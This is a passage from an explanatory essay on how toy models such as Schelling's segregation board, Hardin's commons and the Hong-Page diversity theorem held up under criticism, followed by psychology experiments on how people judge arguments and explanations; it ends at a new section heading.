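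The model is probably popular partly because it is easy to try. Schelling told readers that they could check his result in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper. It is also attractive because it explains a bad outcome without assuming that anyone is a bigot. In *Emergence*, a review whose examples include social segregation, McKenzie (2025) says that toy models may reveal the minimal requirements for a phenomenon. Mild preferences are enough to produce segregation on Schelling's board, but only if they take the form he gave them or another form that has the same effect.

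### A criticism and its correction

An agent with a threshold of one-half is as happy in a neighbourhood that is 51 per cent its own colour as in one that is 100 per cent. Real people may care about the difference. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) tested this in a simulated city with equal numbers of black and white residents and 250,000 dwellings, 15 per cent of them vacant. It measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, which is the share of either group that would have to move to another district for every district to match the city's overall mix. The index starts at 0 in the evenly mixed city and would reach 1 under complete segregation.

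When a neighbourhood's appeal jumped at a threshold share of residents from a person's own group, the city became highly segregated. But when the appeal rose gradually with that share, the segregation index levelled off at about 0.1.

Bruch and Mare then looked at surveys to see which kind of preference people have. In Detroit in 1976, 71 per cent of white respondents said they would move into an area that was 7 per cent black. The share fell steadily, with no sudden drop, to 50 per cent for an area that was 21 per cent black, 26 per cent for one that was 36 per cent black and 16 per cent for one that was 57 per cent black. The average could also decline steadily if each person had a sharp threshold but the thresholds differed, though Bruch and Mare report that allowing for differences between people did not change their results. When they gave the residents of a simulated city the preferences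 from the surveys, the city stayed almost fully mixed. In their article, which won three prizes, they concluded that racial preferences alone might not account for the segregation of American cities.

The sociologists van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) tried to replicate this result and failed, as they report in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, a comment published in the same journal in 2009. They wrote the program twice, with different programmers and in different languages. In both versions, gradual preferences also segregated the city unless people chose their neighbourhoods very haphazardly.

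In these models a number β sets how much preference counts relative to chance. At β = 0 people move at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the neighbourhood they like best. Bruch and Mare's main comparison used β = 1, where someone choosing between a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory neighbourhood picks the unsatisfactory one 27 per cent of the time.

A city with only two neighbourhoods shows why this matters. Let *m* be the share of white residents who live in the first neighbourhood, and suppose that the same share of black residents live in the second. If the groups are equal in size, *m* is also the white share of the first neighbourhood. When everyone chooses again under gradual preferences, the new value is

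*m*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2*m* − 1))).

An even split, *m* = 0.5, stays even. Each round multiplies a small departure from it by about β/2, so departures shrink when β is below 2 and grow when it is above 2. With β = 1, a city that starts at *m* = 0.55 moves to 0.525 in one round and continues towards an even split. With β = 3, it moves to 0.574 and eventually settles at 0.93.

Bruch and Mare had reported that the city stayed mixed even with β as high as 55, but this result came from an error in their code. In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), they acknowledged the error and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high levels of segregation.

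Bruch and Mare also found a mistake in the comment. Van de Rijt and colleagues had claimed that when preferences are strong, gradual ones produce more segregation than thresholds do, but they had stopped their simulations after a million steps. When Bruch and Mare ran theirs many times longer, segregation in the city with thresholds was slowly catching up, so gradual preferences had only produced it faster. Bruch and Mare kept a narrower version of their original claim, that thresholds produce more segregation when preferences are weak.

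The two teams still disagreed about people who like mixed neighbourhoods. van de Rijt and colleagues found that such people could still end up segregated. But their simulated residents were fully satisfied only with an exactly even mix, and preferred being in the majority to being in the minority by the same margin, whereas Black respondents in Detroit were content with a wide range of mixtures. When Bruch and Mare gave everyone the Black respondents' preferences, the index was about 0.1. When they gave everyone the white respondents' preferences, it was very high. So whether a taste for diversity keeps a city mixed depends on how people rank the mixtures on either side of their favourite.

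Someone who stopped following this debate in 2007 would have been left with a prize-winning refutation of Schelling that was due largely to a bug. Bruch and Mare themselves called the segregation in their survey-based simulations unrealistically low, which was a warning sign, but they suggested real-world reasons for the gap, such as differences in income. They also had a convincing explanation of how gradual preferences could keep a city mixed. That explanation is correct at β = 1, which probably made the faulty results at higher values easier to believe.

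### What the checkerboard leaves out

Schelling's result has held under many other changes to his model. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (2025) summarizes several, including a 1991 study in which Clark found that preferences from American surveys differed from Schelling's assumptions but still produced segregation. It also cites Gilbert's 2002 finding that many different kinds of model can generate patterns like those in real cities. A segregated city is therefore weak evidence of mild preferences, since other causes could have produced it.

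Schelling named two of those other causes at the start of his paper and said he was omitting them. One was organized action, legal or illegal, to keep people out. The other was economic sorting, since income affects where people can live and differs between racial groups. Both were powerful in the United States. Richard Rothstein's *The Color of Law* (2017) describes how the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages in and near black neighbourhoods from the 1930s, and how clauses in property deeds barred sales to black buyers.

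Income may also interact with preferences. Bruch and Mare describe how this could work if white residents are richer on average and prefer white neighbours. When some of them cluster together, prices in the area rise, which keeps out more black buyers and makes the area more attractive to other white buyers. A modeller therefore cannot work out each cause's share of the segregation separately and add them up.

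Chicago's index of dissimilarity between black and white residents was 0.835 in 2010, according to *SocioVerse2* (2026), so more than four-fifths of either group would have had to move to create an even mix. *SocioVerse2* lists features of such a city that Schelling's model cannot represent, including irregular geography, preferences that differ between several racial groups, and households' concern with schools, safety, transport, cost and friends. It adds that residents can reason very differently and still produce the same index. A modeller could therefore adjust Schelling's model until it produced an index of 0.835 without learning why Chicago is segregated.

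*The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation arose in America. That is a fair complaint about people who present the checkerboard as the history of a real city, but Schelling did not do that. His ultimate concern was segregation in the United States, but he wrote that his measurements were "unlikely to have any quantitative analogue in the living world". He also warned that we usually cannot infer individual motives from the overall pattern.

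The model shows that extreme separation need not come from an equally extreme wish for it. Sugden, who treats the checkerboard as one of his credible worlds, thinks it can support further conclusions, but any such conclusion about a city needs evidence from that city. Schelling thought that removing economic differences might not undo the segregation they had helped to create, because people's preferences could keep it going. The model can't settle whether this would happen in Chicago, because the answer depends on how strong those preferences are compared with prices and discrimination, which the model leaves out.

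### Hardin's pasture "open to all"

In "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968, the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture that anyone may use and a herder deciding whether to add one more animal. The herder receives all the proceeds from the animal, which Hardin set at about +1. Everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing, so the herder bears only a fraction of −1. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

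With *n* herders who share the damage equally, an animal that does damage *c* brings its owner

1 − *c*/*n*,

while the herders as a group gain 1 − *c*. The owner profits whenever *c* is less than *n*, but the group loses whenever *c* is more than 1. If ten herders share the pasture and an extra animal does damage of 3, its owner gains 0.7 and the group as a whole loses 2. Hardin's own figures of +1 and −1 would leave the group no worse off, so his argument needs the damage to exceed the proceeds, as it will once the pasture is crowded enough.

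Hardin's main subject was population growth, which he thought governments would have to limit, but his pasture argument found an audience easily because opposing camps could use it for other purposes. Supporters of state control concluded that governments should manage shared resources, while supporters of private property concluded that the pasture should be divided and sold.

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the herders cannot solve the problem themselves. But people who share a pasture often know one another, and can agree on a limit and punish anyone who exceeds it. If they catch a cheat with probability *p* and impose a fine *f*, the cheat's expected gain from an extra animal falls to 1 − *c*/*n* − *pf*. In the example with ten herders, an expected fine *pf* of more than 0.7 makes the extra animal unprofitable.

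Economic theory gave two reasons to doubt that herders could make and enforce their own rules. A promise that nobody can enforce leaves every payoff unchanged, so selfish herders should ignore it. Someone who punishes a cheat loses time and goodwill while everyone shares the benefit, so selfish herders should also leave the punishing to others. On this reasoning, Hardin could safely leave out communication, and rules would have to come from outside.

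### Testing the pasture in a laboratory

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested these predictions in "Covenants With and Without a Sword" (1992). They put students in groups of eight and gave each student 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment and a shared one. The safe investment paid 5 points a token. The shared one paid 23 points a token, minus a quarter of a point for every token the group put there, so like the pasture, it paid everyone less as people used it more.

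If the group puts in a total of *X* tokens, its profit above the safe return is *X*(18 − *X*/4). This profit peaks at 324 points, when *X* is 36. But selfish players would each put in 8 tokens, because at that level nobody gains by changing their own investment. The total is then 64 tokens and the profit is 128 points, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Theory predicted this outcome whether or not the players could talk.

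| What the group could do | Profit as a share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then adopt its own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups whose members could neither talk nor fine one another did even worse than the theory predicted. A single conversation more than doubled their profit, although nobody could enforce the agreement. Participants used it to work out how much to invest and to promise to stick to that amount, and most did. Fines alone helped little, because players without an agreement spent a lot of money punishing one another. Fines worked very well in groups that had talked and chosen to allow them, although those groups may have been more cooperative from the start.

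Students playing for small sums are in a very different situation from herders whose living depends on the grass, so Ostrom's evidence from real communities matters at least as much. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. Villagers could easily check this, and officials could fine anyone who broke the rule. She found similarly long-lived arrangements for irrigation in Spain and the Philippines and for forests and meadows in Japan. The successful communities usually had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

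Ostrom also described failures, such as the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where competing groups of fishers never managed to agree on and enforce limits. She chose her cases to find out what successes had in common, so they don't show how often communities succeed. But the successes do refute the claim that users can never govern a shared resource without a private owner or the state.

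Hardin's result holds in the situation he described, where users can neither keep newcomers out nor make and enforce an agreement. Fishing on the high seas has often been like this, and greenhouse gas emissions are similar because every country can add to them and no authority can stop it. In 1998 Hardin wrote that his most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged" before "commons". His original essay had recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which is a fair description of Törbel, but he had overlooked that the herders might arrange it themselves.

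The omission had practical consequences. Nepal nationalized its forests in 1957, and villagers who had limited their own use lost the authority to keep others out. In Ostrom's account, the state could not guard the forests well enough to replace the old rules, so a policy meant to prevent overuse made the forests more like the open pasture Hardin described. Nepal later began returning control to villages.

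### Hong and Page's diverse problem solvers

Lu Hong and Scott Page published their model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2004. It consists of a simulation and a theorem, and the two are easier to judge separately.

The simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver starts at one point and tries to reach one with a higher value. It has three step lengths, each a different whole number from 1 to 12, and tries them in a fixed order, moving whenever a step leads to a higher value. It stops when none of its steps helps. There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers, and each solver's score is the average value it reaches from all starting points. Members of a group take turns, each continuing from where the last one stopped, until none of them can reach a higher value.

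Hong and Page compared a team of the ten solvers with the best individual scores to a team of ten chosen at random. The team of top scorers averaged about 92.6 and the random team about 94.5. The top scorers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. A random solver lacks any given step length with probability 3/4, so the chance that all ten lack it is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 per cent. The random team therefore has, on average, more than 11 of the 12 possible lengths, and it stops only where nearly every point within reach is lower.

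Hong and Page's theorem is more general, but it needs strong assumptions. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, sets them out one by one. In plain words, the main ones are:

- Everyone agrees on how good each possible solution is, no two solutions are equally good, and one is the best.
- A solver never makes a solution worse, but no solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
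- Whenever a solution is not the best, at least one kind of solver can improve it.
- One kind of solver has the highest average score.
- There are unlimited identical copies of every kind of solver, and group members take turns until nobody can improve the solution.

Given these assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a big enough pool will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. In a very big pool, the best individuals are all copies of the same solver, so they get stuck wherever one of them would. A large random group contains every kind of solver, so somebody can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution.

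Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, *a* to *d*, and three kinds of solver. The table shows where each solver goes from each solution.

| Solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If every starting point is equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the others about 0.69. Ten copies of solver 1 also average 0.75, because they all get stuck at *b*. Ten solvers drawn at random, with each kind equally likely, include both solver 1 and solver 2 about 97 per cent of the time, and those two together always reach *d*. But a team of only those two would do just as well. The group of "the best" does worse here because it consists of identical solvers, which is not what people usually mean by a team of experts.

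### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts of the model in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it, because they had not assumed that every solution has a different value. Adding the assumption repairs the proof, but she argued that the repaired theorem is trivial and has no bearing on real teams. She also argued that the random group did well in the simulation because it was random, not because it was diverse.

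Most of the replies defended the simulation. Daniel Kuehn answered Thompson in 2017, and in 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer argued in "Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability" that diversity does explain the random group's success. The structure of the simulation supports Singer, because drawing solvers at random is just an easy way to collect different step lengths. Someone could instead deliberately pick four solvers whose step lengths are 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. Together they would have all 12 step lengths, so the group could stop only at a point higher than the next 12.

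Thompson's objection to the theorem is harder to answer. The assumptions guarantee that somebody can always improve the solution and that the best individuals are clones, which leaves little to prove. The simulation contains no clones, so it is better evidence that a team of the best individuals can perform poorly.

The simulation's result does not hold for every kind of problem. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the problem in "Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities" (2019). On Hong and Page's circle, the values of neighbouring points are unrelated. A solver with a high score on one circle may therefore do no better than average on the next, so its high score is largely luck. Grim and colleagues made the circle smoother, so that nearby points had similar values. Some solvers were then good at a whole class of problems, which is closer to what people mean by expertise,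 and groups of the best solvers could beat random groups. Which group did better also depended on the range of step lengths available and on how group members worked together.

To use the model, a manager therefore has to know how rugged the team's problem is, but nobody has a good way to measure ruggedness for the problems that companies or parliaments face. Members of real teams, unlike simulated ones, may also misunderstand one another, run out of time or disagree about which solution is better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to argue that cognitively diverse groups of citizens can govern well. Disagreement seems the most serious of these difficulties for her argument, since much of politics consists of disputes over what counts as an improvement. Romaniega adds that under the theorem's assumptions the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously,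 whereas debates in political assemblies usually end without unanimity.

None of this shows that diversity is useless, and Romaniega says it may be one important factor among others. Hong and Page acknowledged that their model ignored the time and effort that communication takes. The model gives a good reason not to choose a team by ranking individuals on a single test, because the people with the highest scores may all have the same blind spots. But it does not support the general claim that diversity matters more than ability.

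### What happened when critics changed the models

All three conclusions are easier to remember than the conditions they depend on. The phrase "diversity trumps ability" leaves out the theorem's assumptions about clones and smoothness, and "the tragedy of the commons" leaves out the word "unmanaged", which Hardin later wished he had included. Each conclusion followed from its set-up, except that Hong and Page's theorem was missing an assumption. The serious disagreement was about what the set-ups represented.

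Some of these conclusions held up better than others when critics changed the assumptions. Communication and enforceable rules can save Hardin's pasture, and a smoother problem can make a team of experts better than a random one. Schelling's model still produced segregation when gradual preferences replaced thresholds, as long as people's choices were not too random. But this does not make it a better explanation of Chicago, because discrimination and income differences can also produce segregation. Ostrom could test the effect of communication by comparing groups that were allowed to talk with groups that were not, but no such experiment can show how segregated Chicago would have been without its housing policies.

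The dispute over Schelling also shows that critics' models need the same checks as the originals. Van de Rijt and colleagues obtained source code from Bruch and Mare, wrote two independent versions of the program, and solved a simplified case by algebra before they were confident that the error was not their own. They still stopped their simulations too early, and Bruch and Mare found that mistake only by running the corrected program for longer.

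## Experiments on how people judge explanations and models

Bruch and Mare's explanation of their faulty results probably made those results easier to believe, but one case isn't enough to test that guess. Psychologists can test the general idea by showing people versions of an argument or study that differ in one feature, such as whether the conclusion is believable or how many of the relevant facts are included. Most participants have been students or people paid to take part online, who judged short arguments, news stories and summaries of research. Hardly any were modellers assessing a real model.

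Many experimenters report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A score picked at random from the higher group beats one from the lower group 56 per cent of the time at 0.2 and 64 per cent at 0.5, compared with 50 per cent when there is no effect.

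### Believable conclusions and bad arguments

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although that is true in real life, because the premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people disbelieve.

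In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic arguments like these, usually inside a short passage written like a newspaper article. They told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often students accepted each kind of argument.

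| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

When conclusions were believable, students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones. In the second, some students saw only the two premises without the surrounding passage, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. The instructions in the third put more stress on logical necessity, yet students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Logic still influenced their answers, since they accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable.

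People's belief in the conclusion affected their judgments of invalid arguments more than their judgments of valid ones. Evans and colleagues considered the explanation that people accept a believable conclusion without checking the argument, and examine the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. If so, people who like a model's conclusion might never examine its assumptions. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this explanation selective scrutiny. They contrast it with the possibility that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means, and accept a believable conclusion because the premises don't rule it out.

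The simplest version of selective scrutiny does not fit all the evidence. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answers. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 29 who accepted it mentioned both premises, but only 1 of the 19 who rejected it did. Disbelieving the conclusion apparently did not lead most of them to check the premises, although people's accounts of their own reasoning can be rationalizations. In a later experiment, reported in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, participants looked at the premises for longer when logic and belief conflicted, which suggests that they noticed the conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, also found that their 157 participants answered conflicting problems more slowly and less accurately.

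In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that believing an argument's conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" without affecting their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Psychologists call such a change in willingness a response bias. In the standard model, each argument gives a person some impression of strength, valid arguments make a stronger impression on average, and the person answers "valid" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Suppose the two averages are one standard deviation apart. With a threshold halfway between them, a person accepts 69 per cent of valid arguments and 31 per cent of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one standard deviation, the figures become 93 and 69 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 24 points, which makes the person look less logical even though they can tell the arguments apart as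 well as before.

For the third Plymouth experiment, this model puts valid and invalid arguments 0.9 standard deviations apart when the conclusions were believable and 1.6 apart when they were not. A lower threshold alone doesn't explain that difference, though 32 students are too few to settle the matter. In 2018 Dries Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that belief had no general effect on the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although the effect depended on differences between individuals. Dube and colleagues therefore seem to be mostly right. A lower threshold is still harmful, because people who demand less of an argument when they like its conclusion will accept more bad arguments.

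Experiments with research reports come closer to the way people judge models. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and showed them two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates before and after states introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. The experimenters varied which method produced which result. Students on both sides thought the study supporting their view was better. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the same study sound when its result fitted their beliefs and poor when it did not.

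Part of this could be reasonable, because someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder also has some reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite, just as physicists doubt the argument for a lifting rotor that stands still. That defence doesn't apply to the syllogisms, because the students only had to judge whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

### Missing causes and missing facts

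Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used one for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief, and a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

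People who saw the full tree assigned a total of about 39 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 8 to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without those three branches. This group should have assigned about 47 failures to "all other problems", the original 8 plus the 39 from the missing branches, but they assigned only 14. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing branches, although they knew that cars have starters and ignition systems.

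Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people make too little allowance for causes missing from a fault tree. These causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what counts as "other", or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a tree's subject made better allowance for missing branches, but still not enough.

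A pruned fault tree is a simple model with omitted inputs, so this experiment is among the most relevant for people who use toy models. The participants had an advantage over most readers of such models because their tree included a branch labelled "all other causes" for whatever was missing, which Akerlof's market and Schelling's checkerboard lack.

The mechanics could in principle have remembered what was missing, but Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested people who had no way of knowing. They recruited 1,261 Americans online to read about an invented school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. Everyone else read the neutral information and the three arguments for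 only one side.

Readers given about half the information rated it just as adequate as the control group rated the full set, and felt just as competent to make a recommendation. What they read strongly affected their recommendations. In the control group, 55 per cent favoured merging, compared with about 88 per cent of those who had read only the arguments for it and 23 per cent of those who had read only the arguments against. Readers of one-sided articles were also more confident, averaging 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for the control group (*d* = 0.30). All the groups expected most other people to agree with them.

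The adequacy scale also included questions about whether the information was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and three good arguments for merging could be all of these. But when the experimenters asked directly whether readers understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, the averages were again similar, at about two-thirds of the maximum. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that readers who cannot know that anything is missing will assume they have enough information. They reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position, which is true of someone who first meets a subject through a model of it.

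Gehlbach and colleagues predicted that readers of one-sided articles would keep their first view after seeing the other side, but encouragingly, this prediction failed. Most readers did keep their view, but enough changed their minds that the final recommendations were close to the control group's, and average confidence fell slightly. The researchers suspect that minds changed easily because nobody had an earlier opinion about an invented school. A critic who supplies an input missing from a model may therefore find it easier to persuade newcomers to the model than people who have defended it for years.

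### Feelings of insight

Nguyen's hypothesis that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop thinking is hard to test directly. It is easier to produce a related feeling, the sudden "aha" of solving a puzzle, and see whether it changes what people believe. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues did this in "The Dark Side of Eureka" (2020). They gave 300 participants statements that each came with an anagram to solve. Participants rated statements, including false ones, as more likely to be true when they had solved the anagram, and the effect was especially strong when they reported an aha moment (*d* = 0.63).

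Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the test with 3,000 Americans, using claims that nobody can easily prove or refute. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful" followed by a blank and the letters "oinliusl", with 15 seconds to find the word "illusion". Participants then rated the completed claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true) and said whether they had experienced an aha moment. In the first 1,500 people, claims with an aha moment averaged 7.2 and claims without one averaged 6.4. In a replication with the other 1,500, the averages were 7.3 and 6.5. The effect sizes were 0.23 and 0.25, much smaller than in 2020. The difference remained when only correctly solved anagrams were counted, so solving the puzzle didn't fully explain it.

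These comparisons cannot establish that aha moments caused the higher ratings, because the aha moments were not randomly assigned. Participants reported them after rating the claim, so how true the claim sounded could have affected whether they reported one. Laukkonen and colleagues also compared people who solved anagrams with a randomly assigned group who saw only complete claims, and the anagram group gave higher ratings. But the researchers had excluded participants who solved no anagrams or had no aha moments, among others. These exclusions removed more than a third of the anagram group, so the two groups were no longer comparable.

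A second experiment, with 1,564 people, addressed some of these problems by giving everyone anagrams. One group solved an anagram that completed the claim in front of them, while another solved it and then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. Both groups reported aha moments on just over 40 per cent of trials. The first group's truth ratings averaged 6.9 and the second's 6.0 (*d* = 0.50). Two further groups, who rated each claim before solving an anagram, also averaged about 6. Timing therefore matters, but part of the difference may come from completing a sentence oneself rather than from the feeling of insight. Fewer than half the participants remained after exclusions. The article gives their total as 676, but its group sizes add up to 559.

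Laukkonen and colleagues emphasize that aha moments usually accompany correct ideas. Their figures for the first 1,500 people imply that participants solved about 64 per cent of the anagrams that gave them an aha moment and about 22 per cent of the rest. In an earlier study, people squeezed a handle when a solution came to them, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right. Laukkonen and colleagues think people have learned to use the feeling as a quick guide to whether an idea is good. The feeling misleads when one thing, such as an anagram, causes it and it makes people more confident about something else.

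Toy models could easily lead to this kind of mistake. Someone who finally sees why the counters separate in Schelling's model has had a real insight about the board, and the feeling of insight might also make a claim about Chicago seem truer. None of the anagram experiments tested this. In those experiments, the feeling changed ratings by less than one point on a 12-point scale, but an insight relevant to the claim might have a larger effect than an unrelated puzzle.

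### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked whether irrelevant science makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One of their 18 examples was people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read versions of these explanations with irrelevant words added about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry.

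All three groups in the study, 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts, preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople, so the original result was not due to chance.

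Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, tested 430 people online, from people with no high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original study, the effect did not depend significantly on whether the explanation was good or bad. The researchers were surprised by how little people preferred good explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, good ones averaged 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, and some experts gave high marks to statements that explained nothing.

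Different examples also produced very different ratings. In university classes between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the example about overestimating what others know, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 but made little difference to the bad explanation's. Väth and colleagues report that this pattern became clear only after about 400 ratings, and that individual classes varied widely. A small study using one or two explanations could easily have been misleading.

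There is weaker evidence for a separate claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more persuasive. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce it. People do seem to like other unhelpful features of explanations. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that earlier experiments found people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes, or added an empty label for the thing they explained. The preference for more causes is some evidence against the idea that toy models persuade people just by being simple.

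Mathematics can impress people in a similar way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, paid 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. One was about food sharing among foragers, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the chances of finding a job. Eriksson picked one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. None of the equation's symbols corresponded to anything in the abstract.

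| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain was small, about 0.22 standard deviations. Only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to show whether the equation influenced that group. Experience of reading research did not protect people, since those who had read more than 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between groups but notes that the experiment did not test this, since the groups could have differed in other ways.

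The result does not apply directly to toy models, because their equations usually mean something. It is still a reason for caution about the mathematics in a paper like Akerlof's, since a reader who cannot follow the algebra may judge the claim about real cars more favorably simply because the algebra is there.

### Explaining how something works

People can often discover the limits of their understanding by trying to write an explanation. In "The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science" (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again, this time lower. The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale graduate students, but Rozenblit and Keil found the same pattern among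 undergraduates at Yale and at a less selective university. They called this tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion was weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, the plots of films and the steps of a recipe. Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why mechanisms are different. People can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowing it from memory. Knowing that a lock has pins can feel like knowing how the pins stop it turning. People also recite plots and recipes fairly often but seldom have to explain how a lock works, so they rarely find out that they can't.

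Someone who knows a toy model well may be especially prone to the second of these mistakes. Knowing that "preferences" cause segregation on Schelling's board can feel like knowing how families choose homes in a real city. Väth and colleagues cite research in which even experts overestimated how well they understood their own specialized fields.

Writing an explanation shows people that they understand less than they thought, but it may not change their conclusions. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how political policies work became less sure that they understood them and took more moderate positions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with more than 1,000 participants in all. Their participants also reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions remained as extreme as before.

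## Surveys and experiments on philosophical cases

Philosophers often treat verdicts on imagined cases as data. If a theory of knowledge implies that someone in a story knows something, and readers feel sure that the person doesn't, philosophers count this against the theory. For most of the twentieth century, the verdicts came from whoever wrote the story and a few colleagues. Since about 2000, researchers who call themselves experimental philosophers have presented such stories to thousands of people, varying details that shouldn't affect the verdict.

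### The order of the questions

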